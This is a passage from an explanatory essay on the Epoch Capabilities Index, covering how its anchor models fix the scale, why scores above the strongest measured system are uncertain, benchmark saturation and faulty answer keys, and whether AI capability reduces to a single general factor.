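|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 23% | 59% | 91% |
| ARC-AGI | 4% | 72% | over 99% |

Such conversions are the most concrete way to interpret an ECI score, but they only cover tests already in the index. They also depend on the S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% instead, and it fitted the scores about equally well.

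The paper suggests a more intuitive unit, the "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump", which is the distance between two models that many researchers have used. On the paper's scale the jump is 1.05 units, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, is about half a jump above GPT-4. In the September data, a jump is 23.8 ECI points, and Claude Fable 5.2, which holds the record, is almost exactly one jump above GPT-5. But GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which makes the size of the jump uncertain, so Claude Fable 5.2 could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 jumps above GPT-5.

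Ho and colleagues doubt how useful this unit is for predicting the future. They ask what tasks systems two jumps beyond the best of their time could perform, but they have no answer. Intuitions about models are often vague, and it is unclear how far to trust them. Users' impressions may also reflect a model's speed or low price, which the index ignores. Today, two further jumps would mean an ECI of about 222. Someone who remembers the change from GPT-4 to GPT-5 knows what one jump brought, but cannot tell from that score which new tasks the next two would bring.

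The paper's other suggestion is to translate capability into METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models for which METR had published horizons and checked it on the rest:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The fit was good, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would mean that capability predicts the logarithm of the horizon perfectly. The median R² for single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 3 hours, compared with METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon doubles every 0.19 units, or about 4.5 ECI points, which is close to the 5 points per doubling that Epoch AI gave as a rule of thumb when it launched the index.

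By that rule, 24 points would be 4.8 doublings, and Claude Fable 5.2 would have a horizon of about 64 hours. This figure is doubtful because the rule fit poorly for an earlier model. Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 points above GPT-5 in September, so its horizon should have been about 4½ hours, but METR had estimated 12, with a confidence interval that began at 5. METR's current tasks cannot show whether the rule holds for stronger models, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Agreement between the two measures would also be weaker evidence now than in 2025, because Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the benchmarks in the index.

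Points can also be converted into calendar time. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 correspond to about 20 months of progress, but the actual interval was 15 months. Epoch AI's trend predicted a best score of 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1, so the record is near the top of that range.

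### What has to stay fixed in an anchor

Unlike the freezing point of pure silver, which any laboratory can reproduce, a model's name does not guarantee a fixed reference. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the October 2024 version scores 4.3 points higher than the June version that serves as the anchor. If Epoch AI had set the October version at 130 instead, the 15.7 points between it and GPT-5 would have been stretched to 20, and the current record would be about 181. Either version is a legitimate anchor, but anyone who confuses them will misread the scale. A newer version can also score lower, as with GPT-4, whose June 2023 version scores 4.3 points below the one from March.

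The amount of reasoning also affects a model's score. In the early table, Epoch AI listed the same model separately for different settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with up to 32,000 reasoning tokens (word fragments), a difference of more than a fifth of the distance between the anchors. The upper anchor was GPT-5 at medium effort, and the same model at high effort scored 149.6.

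Epoch AI now takes a model's best result on each benchmark across effort levels and the companies that host the model. The GPT-5 score fixed at 150 therefore combines the model's best runs, and perhaps no single setting matches it. If someone obtains a better result from GPT-5, its score stays at 150 and the other models' scores adjust instead. By September 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score had moved to 146.9, although the model was the same. The pooling of settings, new benchmark results and the new statistical method may all have contributed.

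Scaffolds, the software that lets many models run code or carry out a task in steps, cause a similar problem. Ho and colleagues left out scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark, but the outside results they collected generally did not use the same scaffold for every model. An anchor's value therefore applies to a model together with its test conditions.

Sometimes it is unclear which model answered. When safeguards in Claude Fable 5 blocked a prompt, testers could count the task as a failure or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded such a switch on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. A score that includes the older model's answers measures a combination of the two models, which may be what a customer wants to know but makes the score a poor anchor.

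Researchers can test an anchor on new benchmarks only while its developer keeps it available. Anthropic, for example, suspended access to Claude Fable 5 after its release in June 2026 and later restored it. If an anchor became unavailable, its old scores would remain, and other models could still link it to newer tests. Losing the lower anchor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would matter little. It scored only 1% on FrontierMath, so running it on even harder benchmarks would add almost no information.

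Models with downloadable weights would be easier to preserve, because anyone could store the files and repeat the tests under the same conditions. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at 129.0, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 149.2, were both close to the present anchors in September. However, Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of such models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make their scores less representative of general capability. Epoch AI says it may revisit its calibration points in any case. Switching anchors would do no harm as long as it published the conversion.

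### Anthropic's internal version

Two indexes can use the same method and still produce scores that cannot be compared. For example, Anthropic has adapted the code of Epoch AI's index for internal use. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from the public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones.

If no model had taken benchmarks from both groups, each group would have its own undetermined zero and unit, and the data could not relate the two scales. A few shared results connect the scales only loosely, and an unusual result from one linking model can shift the entire internal group. An internal score of 174 therefore need not correspond to a public score of 174, even if both indexes put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic can still use its version to compare its successive models,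 as long as they take mostly the same internal tests.

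## What goes wrong above the strongest system measured?

The ECI is most reliable where many models have taken the same benchmarks and got middling scores. Such results are scarce near the record of 174, and there are none above it. A score of 200 or 350 would therefore depend on the curves, the unit and the tests working the same way there as they do at lower scores. Some of the possible errors also point in the same direction, so they could add up.

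### Flat curves and wrong answer keys

WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. The logistic curve predicts these scores for a system at the present record and for one that is 10 points more capable:

| Benchmark | ECI 174 | ECI 184 | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 90.8% | 95.6% | about 5 |
| ARC-AGI | 99.75% | 99.97% | 0.22 |

Distinguishing the gap from chance at the usual 95% level would take about 200 questions on a question-and-answer test with the shallow slope, and about 2,300 with the steep slope.

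Those 2,300 questions would also need almost perfect answer keys, because one wrong key in 460 would lower a flawless system's score by 0.22 points, as much as the whole gap. Hard tests can have far more errors than that. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 questions written by subject experts. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a close review of 99 of the benchmark's physics questions found 16 with a wrong or unphysical reference answer. Epoch AI rescales scores to allow for known errors, but to detect a gap of 0.22 points, it would need to know the error rate to within less than 0.22 points.

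Epoch AI's statistical model cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so the fitting procedure records anything above 99.9% as 99.9%. On ARC-AGI, the curve predicts 99.9% at an ECI of about 178, so a perfect score there looks the same whether the system belongs at 180 or at 350.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined how common saturation is. For each of 60 text-only benchmarks, they compared the best score with the fifth-best:

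S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

An S near 1 means chance alone could explain the differences among the top five models. Twenty-nine benchmarks reached 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

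The count of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues chose to calculate the standard error. They treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate. With this method, if five models score between 95% and 97% on 1,000 questions, S is 0.85. If all 1,000 questions count, S is 0.005, which falls in the lowest of their five categories. When they counted every question across the whole sample, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category.

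Larger tests are the obvious remedy, and they were less saturated in the study, partly because the formula gives a smaller standard error when there are more questions. Benchmarks written by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

Another remedy is to demand consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on easy prompts in families of four. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, but 80.5% to 92.4% when a family counted only if a model succeeded consistently across it. The stricter score is useful for anyone who needs a dependable system, but most of the wider spread comes from multiplying success rates over four prompts. If failures were independent, 96% and 98% would become 85% and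 92%. The stricter rule makes small differences easier to see without adding harder questions.

### Benchmarks that almost every model fails

Harder questions bring the opposite problem, because the curve is also flat at the bottom. Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 scores 2% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is about 169 if its slope is 0.21, but about 199 if its slope is 0.08. Low scores are weak evidence of the slope, so the first system to score 50% could have an ECI of about 169 or about 199.

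Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks in their data were well beyond the best models' capabilities, but they think these difficulty estimates are somewhat too high. The newest benchmarks had few high scores, so most of the data came from the flat part of the curve, where scores change little with capability.

This problem goes away once models start to succeed, as they did on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, while GPT-5.5 later reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name had scored 98% by September. Scores like GPT-5.5's establish a benchmark's difficulty, but they arrived only when the best models had caught up with Tier 4, and a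 few months later the benchmark could hardly separate the strongest systems. Using Tier 4's difficulty to mark out the scale above the best model before those scores arrived would have meant relying on one of the least certain numbers in the index.

The strongest models' scores also change. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra's ECI at 166, while Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put it at 169. Whatever the reason, three points is about a fifth of a year's progress at the recent pace.

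### The leverage of two close anchors

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart, so a small error in their distance becomes a large one far above them. Suppose GPT-5's test results understate its ability, and the true distance between the anchors is 10% larger. If all other models keep their raw distances from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each score's distance from 130 has to be divided by 1.1:

| Published ECI | Corrected ECI | Error |
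|---|---|---|
| 174 | 170 | 4 |
| 230 | 221 | 9 |
| 350 | 330 | 20 |

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results were at fault instead, and distances from GPT-5 stayed fixed, 174 would become 172 and 230 would become 223.

The best reply is that such an error changes the unit equally for every model. It doesn't change the order of the models or the ratios between gaps among models other than the anchors, so a forecaster can still compare this year's gain with last year's. The error does affect statements that measure gaps against the anchors, such as that Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-5 is 1.2 times GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

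An error in an anchor's position would matter less if the anchors were further apart. With anchors at 130 and 170, the same two-point error would make the distance between them only 5% too short, and a score of 230 would come out as 225. However, a model near 170 has fewer informative results than GPT-5, so its position is less certain.

### Equal steps

Even perfectly measured anchors would leave open whether 10 points represent the same step at 130 as at 230. The psychometrician Frederic Lord argued in 1975, and *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) restates, that anyone can stretch or squeeze the scale in any way that preserves the order, as long as the curve of every item changes to match. Replacing abilities with their exponentials is one example.

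Suppose we leave the ECI unchanged up to 150 and double all distances above that. Claude Fable 5.2 moves from 174 to 198, and a benchmark of difficulty 160 moves to 170. Above 150, every curve becomes half as steep. The predicted scores stay the same, so no benchmark result can favour one version over the other. But Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-5 doubles from 1.2 to 2.4 anchor distances.

The data do not even show that the scale goes on forever. *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (2023) gives the formula for a more drastic change:

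P(θ) = Q[F⁻¹(θ)]

Here Q is an item's original curve and P is its new curve. F converts each original ability into the new ability θ, the share of test-takers below it, which always lies between 0 and 1. The two versions are equivalent, although the original ability scale has no upper limit and the new one ends at 1.

*Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) quotes a simple check from Stevens: if a scale still serves its purpose when its values are squared or cubed, it isn't an interval scale. Squaring every ECI score would still let a reader see which model is best, but it would change the measured pace of progress. Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-5 would grow from 1.2 to 1.4 anchor distances, and a steady yearly gain would become an accelerating one.

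Some psychometricians count a fitted coordinate as a measurement only if it meets a further condition. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) requires that greater ability always make a perfect score on the whole test more likely and a score of zero less likely. This requirement is sensible, but it concerns only the order of abilities, so the version of the ECI with its upper part doubled meets it as well as the original does.

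A stronger reply is that the logistic model has to fit many benchmarks on one scale. If it is right, plotting models' log odds of success on ARC-AGI against their log odds on WeirdML should give a straight line with a slope of 0.21 / 0.08, or about 2.6. Relabelling abilities cannot create or destroy that line, so checking for it tests the model itself. *An Anchored Logistic Family* uses the same reasoning to compare its own curves with the logistic ones. Its one-parameter version only relabels the usual model, so the two cannot be told apart using data, but its two- and three-parameter versions differ from the usual models in ways that can be detected in data.

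If the line is straight, all the curves have the simple logistic form on at least one scale, which is a reason to prefer that scale. The reason is not decisive, because the formula with exponential abilities is about as simple. The evidence is also thin so far, because Ho and colleagues got an equally good fit from a straight line with limits at 0% and 100%. Whether the line stays straight above the strongest model can't be checked, because there are no scores to plot there.

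### Questions chosen to defeat current models

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam from questions chosen because AI could not answer them. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), experts made more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and the organisers automatically rejected any question that the AI models answered correctly. About 13,000 questions remained, and expert review reduced these to 2,500.

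An article from the University of Sydney (2026) calls the resulting low scores "the point". When the exam appeared in January 2025, its makers thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of that year, and this turned out to be only slightly too early:

| Model | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | January 2025 | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January 2025 | 4.1% |
| o1 | January 2025 | 8.3% |
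| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 48.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 55.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | later in 2026 | 60.9% (65.0% with tools) |

The test conditions differ. The August figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which uses only the 2,158 questions without images. The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic and were republished in a comparison by the software firm Vellum. That comparison also lists Claude Fable 5 at 57.8% without tools. Human experts score about 90% in their own fields.

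This kind of selection distorts the distances between models. Two equally capable models might each answer half of a large pool of questions correctly, with independent failures. If we keep only the questions the first model got wrong, it scores 0% on the resulting test and the second still scores 50%. A fitted curve would put the second model far ahead. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so the effect is smaller, but it still favours newer models that played no part in the filtering.

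Faulty questions are also especially likely to survive the filter, because a model that answers correctly will appear to fail if the answer key is wrong. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of them passed, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 survivors. The expert review should have removed many of them, but evidently missed some. Of the exam's 2,500 questions, *HLE-Verified* (2026) confirmed 668 as correct and revised another 1,143, which leaves 689 in neither group. Errors accounted for some of the exam's apparent difficulty, since eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on the questions that had been faulty.

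Besides making repairs like these, test makers can filter questions with models that nobody will use as anchors, or choose questions without using any model. The bias also may not last, because newer models now score between 50% and 65%, a range where the exam separates systems well.

### Rolling the anchors upward

The main reply to all these difficulties is that researchers can extend the scale when models outgrow the current tests, by linking harder tests to the existing ones and choosing stronger models as anchors.

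Schools use a similar method to follow children over many years. A third-grade test and a fourth-grade test share a block of questions. Test makers use the difference between the two grades' results on that block to measure how far apart the grades are and to put all the other questions on the same scale. They link fourth grade to fifth in the same way, and so on, until a third-grader and an eighth-grader can be placed on one scale even though they answered none of the same questions.

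Every link adds some error. Suppose each new generation of AI tests extends the scale by 14 points, about a year's progress at the recent pace, and each link has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of links. After four links it is √(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²), or 4 points. If the links are all off by 2 points in the same direction, nothing cancels:

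| Links | Points covered | Total error, independent | Total error, same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 56 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 126 | 6 | 18 |
| 16 | 224 | 8 | 32 |

Getting from 174 to 350 would take about 13 links. If their errors were independent, the total error would be only about 7 points over that distance. An error in the unit would be worse because it compounds. If each link made the unit 5% longer than the one before, the unit would be almost 90% too long by the thirteenth link, and the whole chain would be about 78 points too long.

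The errors are probably in the same direction. New benchmarks tend to start with few good scores, which leads to overestimates of their difficulty, and some benchmark makers remove the questions that current models can answer. Both make the step up to the new benchmark look larger than it is. Later results correct some of the first error, but the older models' scores, which the filtering lowered, stay in the data. But Epoch AI fits dozens of benchmarks at once rather than relying on a single chain, and some of them span several generations of models, so a mistake in one link has less effect.

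The links also require progress to be gradual. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, scores rise from 10% to 90% over about 21 ECI points. At the recent pace, that gain takes 18 months, and companies release many models in that time. If one system arrived more than 21 points ahead of the previous best, such a benchmark might have no model scoring between 10% and 90%. Researchers would then have to rely on benchmarks with shallower slopes, which cover a wider range but measure less precisely.

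Unlike the eighth-graders, the systems at the upper end of this scale do not exist yet. Researchers in 2030 can use rolling anchors to measure how far AI has come since GPT-5, but no one can use them now to find out what a system at 350 would be like.

### Compute as a ruler

To calibrate the scale in advance, researchers would need something like Planck's law. For this purpose, a blogger has suggested measuring intelligence by the logarithm of effective compute, meaning the amount of calculation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. Each tenfold increase would then count as one equal step.

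The idea has some appeal because calculations can be counted without testing the model, and the count has no ceiling at human level. Benchmark scores also tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, one reason Ho and colleagues gave for choosing that shape. The blogger estimates that effective compute is growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, Epoch AI's trend would mean that each tenfold increase adds about 14 ECI points, and a system at 350 would need nearly four trillion times the effective compute of Claude Fable 5.2.

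That number is only as reliable as the assumed IQ gain from a tenfold increase in compute. The blogger guesses that this gain is 50 points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. Gaining 100 IQ points would take 10 times the compute at the top of that range and 10,000 times at the bottom. Actual IQ tests of AI models suggest gains of 15 to 20 points a year, which is below the whole range, though the blogger thinks these tests understate the gains.

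The adjustment for better algorithms is a deeper problem. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they estimate it from how much less compute newer models need to reach a given level of performance, and Ho and colleagues use their own capability scale for this. A measure that relies on such estimates inherits the errors of the scale it was supposed to check. Raw compute would avoid this circularity, but it would give the same value to two models trained with equal compute several years apart, even if the newer one were far better. It would also underrate small models that perform well for the compute spent on them because they learned from the outputs of large ones.

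Lord's argument applies here as well, because treating every tenfold increase in compute as an equal step is a convention. Plotting the same benchmark results against compute instead of its logarithm makes the curves lopsided but no less accurate.

The relation between compute and performance might also change above human level. So far, models have learned largely from human writing. There is no text by writers more intelligent than any human, so further progress may depend on experiments or on fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A tenfold increase in compute could then improve performance much less, or much more, than it has until now.

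## Is there a single quantity for the scale to measure?

Giving each system a single number assumes that all systems, however different in kind, can be ranked in a single order. The logistic formula makes this assumption strict, because it implies that a more capable model should beat a less capable one on every benchmark, apart from random scatter. Ho and colleagues know that the assumption is false, but it can still be a good approximation. To measure intelligence beyond human level, however, the approximation would also have to hold for systems that nobody has built yet.

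### Evidence for a general factor

Among current models, the approximation is fairly good. When Ho and colleagues used their fitted capabilities, difficulties and slopes to predict the benchmark scores, the average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures are somewhat inflated because the fit used the same scores. But models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, even when the subjects differ. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different categories.

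The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in people in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, which he called g. The leading component of people's test results typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The share tends to be larger for AI models. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% for 96 model configurations on twelve. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten.

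Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything, so scores on different benchmarks rise together, just as shoe size and vocabulary both increase with age in children aged 4 to 14. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the general factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the data are also compatible with no fall. The same kind of correction lowered Krakauer's figure from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) corrected for model size instead, which lowered the average correlation between 19 sets of tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. A general factor therefore remains among models of similar age or size, but it is weaker than in the raw scores.

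### One ability or many investments

A strong general factor could arise even if models have no single underlying ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two explanations for such a factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

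The difference matters for a system far above human level. In the deep world, we could expect a system that had beaten everyone at mathematics and programming to be good at designing vaccines too, whereas in the contingent world that would depend on whether its developer had trained it for such work.

Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world. The general component explained about half the variance in its data. The next component separated models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models dominated one end, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". It was only borderline significant, but it matched Anthropic's known focus on coding.

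Other studies find some structure beyond the general factor. Zhu predicted scores on benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use from the other benchmarks. A single average explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%, but three factors did worse than the average when Zhu used prediction methods that fitted the data less well. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 openly available models. The best overall was a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark.

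The general factor may also be weakening as developers specialise. Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. But each group contained only seven models, too few to establish a trend.

### People as test-takers

All these studies compare language models with one another. A harder test of the single order is to add people, whose minds developed in a completely different way. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab treated groups of people as extra models in the Rosetta Stone data. With all the benchmarks included, the average person ranked above the domain experts in capability.

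The average person ranked above expert groups because researchers had mostly given ordinary people common-sense questions and visual puzzles, which are easy for humans but were hard for AI. Experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. The method infers difficulty largely from the models' failures, so ordinary people got a lot of credit for the puzzles. The Lab got a sensible order by removing eight of the 38 benchmarks. Filling in plausible guesses for the missing human scores also moved most of the expert groups back above the average person, so sparse data explain part of the anomaly.

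On VPCT, a test of visual physics, three volunteers scored about 100%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, highly skilled people from other fields scored 22%, worse than guessing. Many AI models have shown the opposite pattern, scoring higher on GPQA Diamond than on VPCT. A single axis can't produce both orders of difficulty.

A later model, published in September 2026, replaces the single ability with four. It predicts a score as follows:

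expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, the four a's are the weights of those abilities on the benchmark, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score from guessing. Because the formula adds the abilities, a strong one can make up for a weak one. A version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once did not produce a stable result.

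The test-takers include nine human tiers, which range from the average person to top performers and committees of experts. Only 6% of the pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score. The average test-taker has about six scores, from which the model has to estimate four abilities. Repeated runs of the fitting procedure produced two different sets of axes, and agreed only after the researchers added two assumptions. The first was that experts never rank below skilled generalists on any axis, and committees never rank below the people who sit on them. The second was that each new release in a family of AI models improves on the last, unless the data showed otherwise.

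These are the resulting axes and the position of the best AI models at the end of August 2026:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above the average person, below the expert tiers |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Above all nine tiers |
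| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody had run these older tests on the best models |

The four-axis model predicted left-out scores better than a one-axis model did, by about 30 times the standard error of the difference. This comparison included people and the puzzles they find easy, so it does not show how much the extra axes would help predict the scores of AI models alone.

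The axes are named for broader abilities than their tests measure. On the science axis, every AI model since 2023 is above all the human tiers, although nobody would have called the models of 2023 better scientists than the experts. Broad recall helps a model score well on these tests. On the hazardous chemistry test, for example, people with doctorates in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

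The result for puzzles depends heavily on the assumed human ordering. None of the expert tiers has a score on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT. The model places experts high on this axis because science and engineering graduates scored 98% on ARC-AGI and the ordering requires experts to be at least as good.

The positions of the human tiers also vary between runs. Six of the ten final runs gave the positions in the table. The other four fitted the scores equally well but placed the tiers differently, with the best AI models still below the average person on fluid intelligence and about to pass every human tier on agentic capabilities.

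The researchers expected AI to match the domain experts on fluid intelligence by spring 2027. Claude Fable 5 was among the strongest models in their data, and Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 11.5 ECI points higher, which is about ten months of progress at the recent pace. If its puzzle-solving improved in step with its overall score, it may already have matched the experts. But this inference assumes that the axes move together, which the four-axis model gives reason to doubt.

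### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that there is no single true scale for better data to reveal. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system is more general if it succeeds with more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments. But there are countless goals and environments, and no uniquely correct way to sort and weigh them. One reasonable scheme might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another equally reasonable one might give it a very different value.

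Using people as the standard does not solve this problem. Humans are good at learning languages, but they cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman and subhuman abilities and makes errors that few people would make. A bizarre error therefore does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not prove that people lack it. A high score on an IQ test does not prove that a system has general intelligence either, since the link between such tests and broader abilities comes from studying humans.

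This argument casts more doubt on the distances between systems than on their order. If one system beats another at every task, it ranks first under any scheme that gives each task some positive weight. But if it leads by 1 unit in one skill and by 9 in another, its overall lead could be anything between 1 and 9, depending on the weights. The choice of weights matters less when abilities rise and fall together, as they largely do among present language models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that a single number loses a lot of information to the extent that the correlations are weak.

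A blogger made the related objection in 2023 that there is no IQ for AI. A person's IQ helps predict how well they will learn other skills. The blogger saw no such correlations in AI and noted that its abilities had arrived in an unexpected order. Models could write essays and rhyming poems before they could reliably count the letter "i" in "inconspicuous". The blogger worried that people would postpone regulation until AI reached some alarming level on a scale that does not exist.

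Several studies have now found correlations, contrary to the claim that there are none. The point about order is better supported, because we still cannot use a high overall score to predict which ability will appear next.

Correlations between whole benchmarks can also hide uneven performance within them. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a 2025 experiment in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems, such as mentioning that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. All the models they tested did substantially worse. Those models are now old, but an average score over hundreds of standard questions would not have revealed the weakness at the time.

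### A profile of ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, measure ten abilities separately. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they take the ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from more than a century of human test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to a total:

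| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile is more informative than the total because it shows that GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but, like GPT-4, no points for storing new long-term memories. The total also depends on weighting all ten abilities equally. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 44%.

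The profile also stops at human level. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in that category. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this limit because they wanted to define human-level AI. Removing it would require harder tests for each ability and evidence that the ten categories, which describe how abilities vary among people, also usefully divide the abilities of AI systems.

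### What this means for anchors

The two models that anchor the ECI differ in their mix of strengths as well as in their overall level. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the five models with the most "Claudiness" and GPT-5 among the five with the least. The distance between them, which defines the ECI's unit, therefore depends on which benchmarks the index includes.

Suppose GPT-5 is 3 raw units ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics but only 1 unit ahead in computer tasks, and a new model is 1 unit ahead of GPT-5 in both. The new model would score 156.7 on an index made up only of mathematics tests, 170 on one made up only of computer tasks, and 160 on an equal mix. Using two anchors with similar profiles would reduce this effect, although the score of a new model with an unusual profile would still change with the mix of tests.

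The axis also depends on which models researchers include. Current language models have similar designs and learn from overlapping collections of text. Many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals, and Hardy and colleagues warn that this biases the results towards the most common families. When Krakauer added models one at a time to a set of five benchmarks, DeepSeek V3 turned the direction of the general factor by 6.4 degrees, more than any other model did. This is a small turn, but DeepSeek V3 is a fairly ordinary language model. A system built on other principles might not fit the axis at all, as happened when the Lab added people.

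Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. Testers could recognise a misfit by comparing the system's scores with the scores the curves predict. But if the system got almost everything right, the predicted and actual scores would both be close to 100%, and testers would not see the misfit.

The natural alternative is to use several scales, each with its own anchors. A system could then be far ahead in science and barely ahead in puzzles without contradiction. For many purposes, separate scales would also be more useful than a combined score. A regulator worried about biological weapons needs to know how capable a system is in biology, but a high combined score could come from law and mathematics.

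The first drawback of this solution is that it needs more anchors. On a single axis, two anchors fix the zero and the unit. With four abilities that can all contribute to every benchmark, as in the formula above, 4 numbers must be fixed for the zeros of the axes and another 16 for their units and directions. Each anchor model supplies four numbers, its position on each axis, so fixing all 20 takes five anchors with suitably different profiles. The four-axis model instead uses assumptions about people and model families to narrow the possible values of these numbers.

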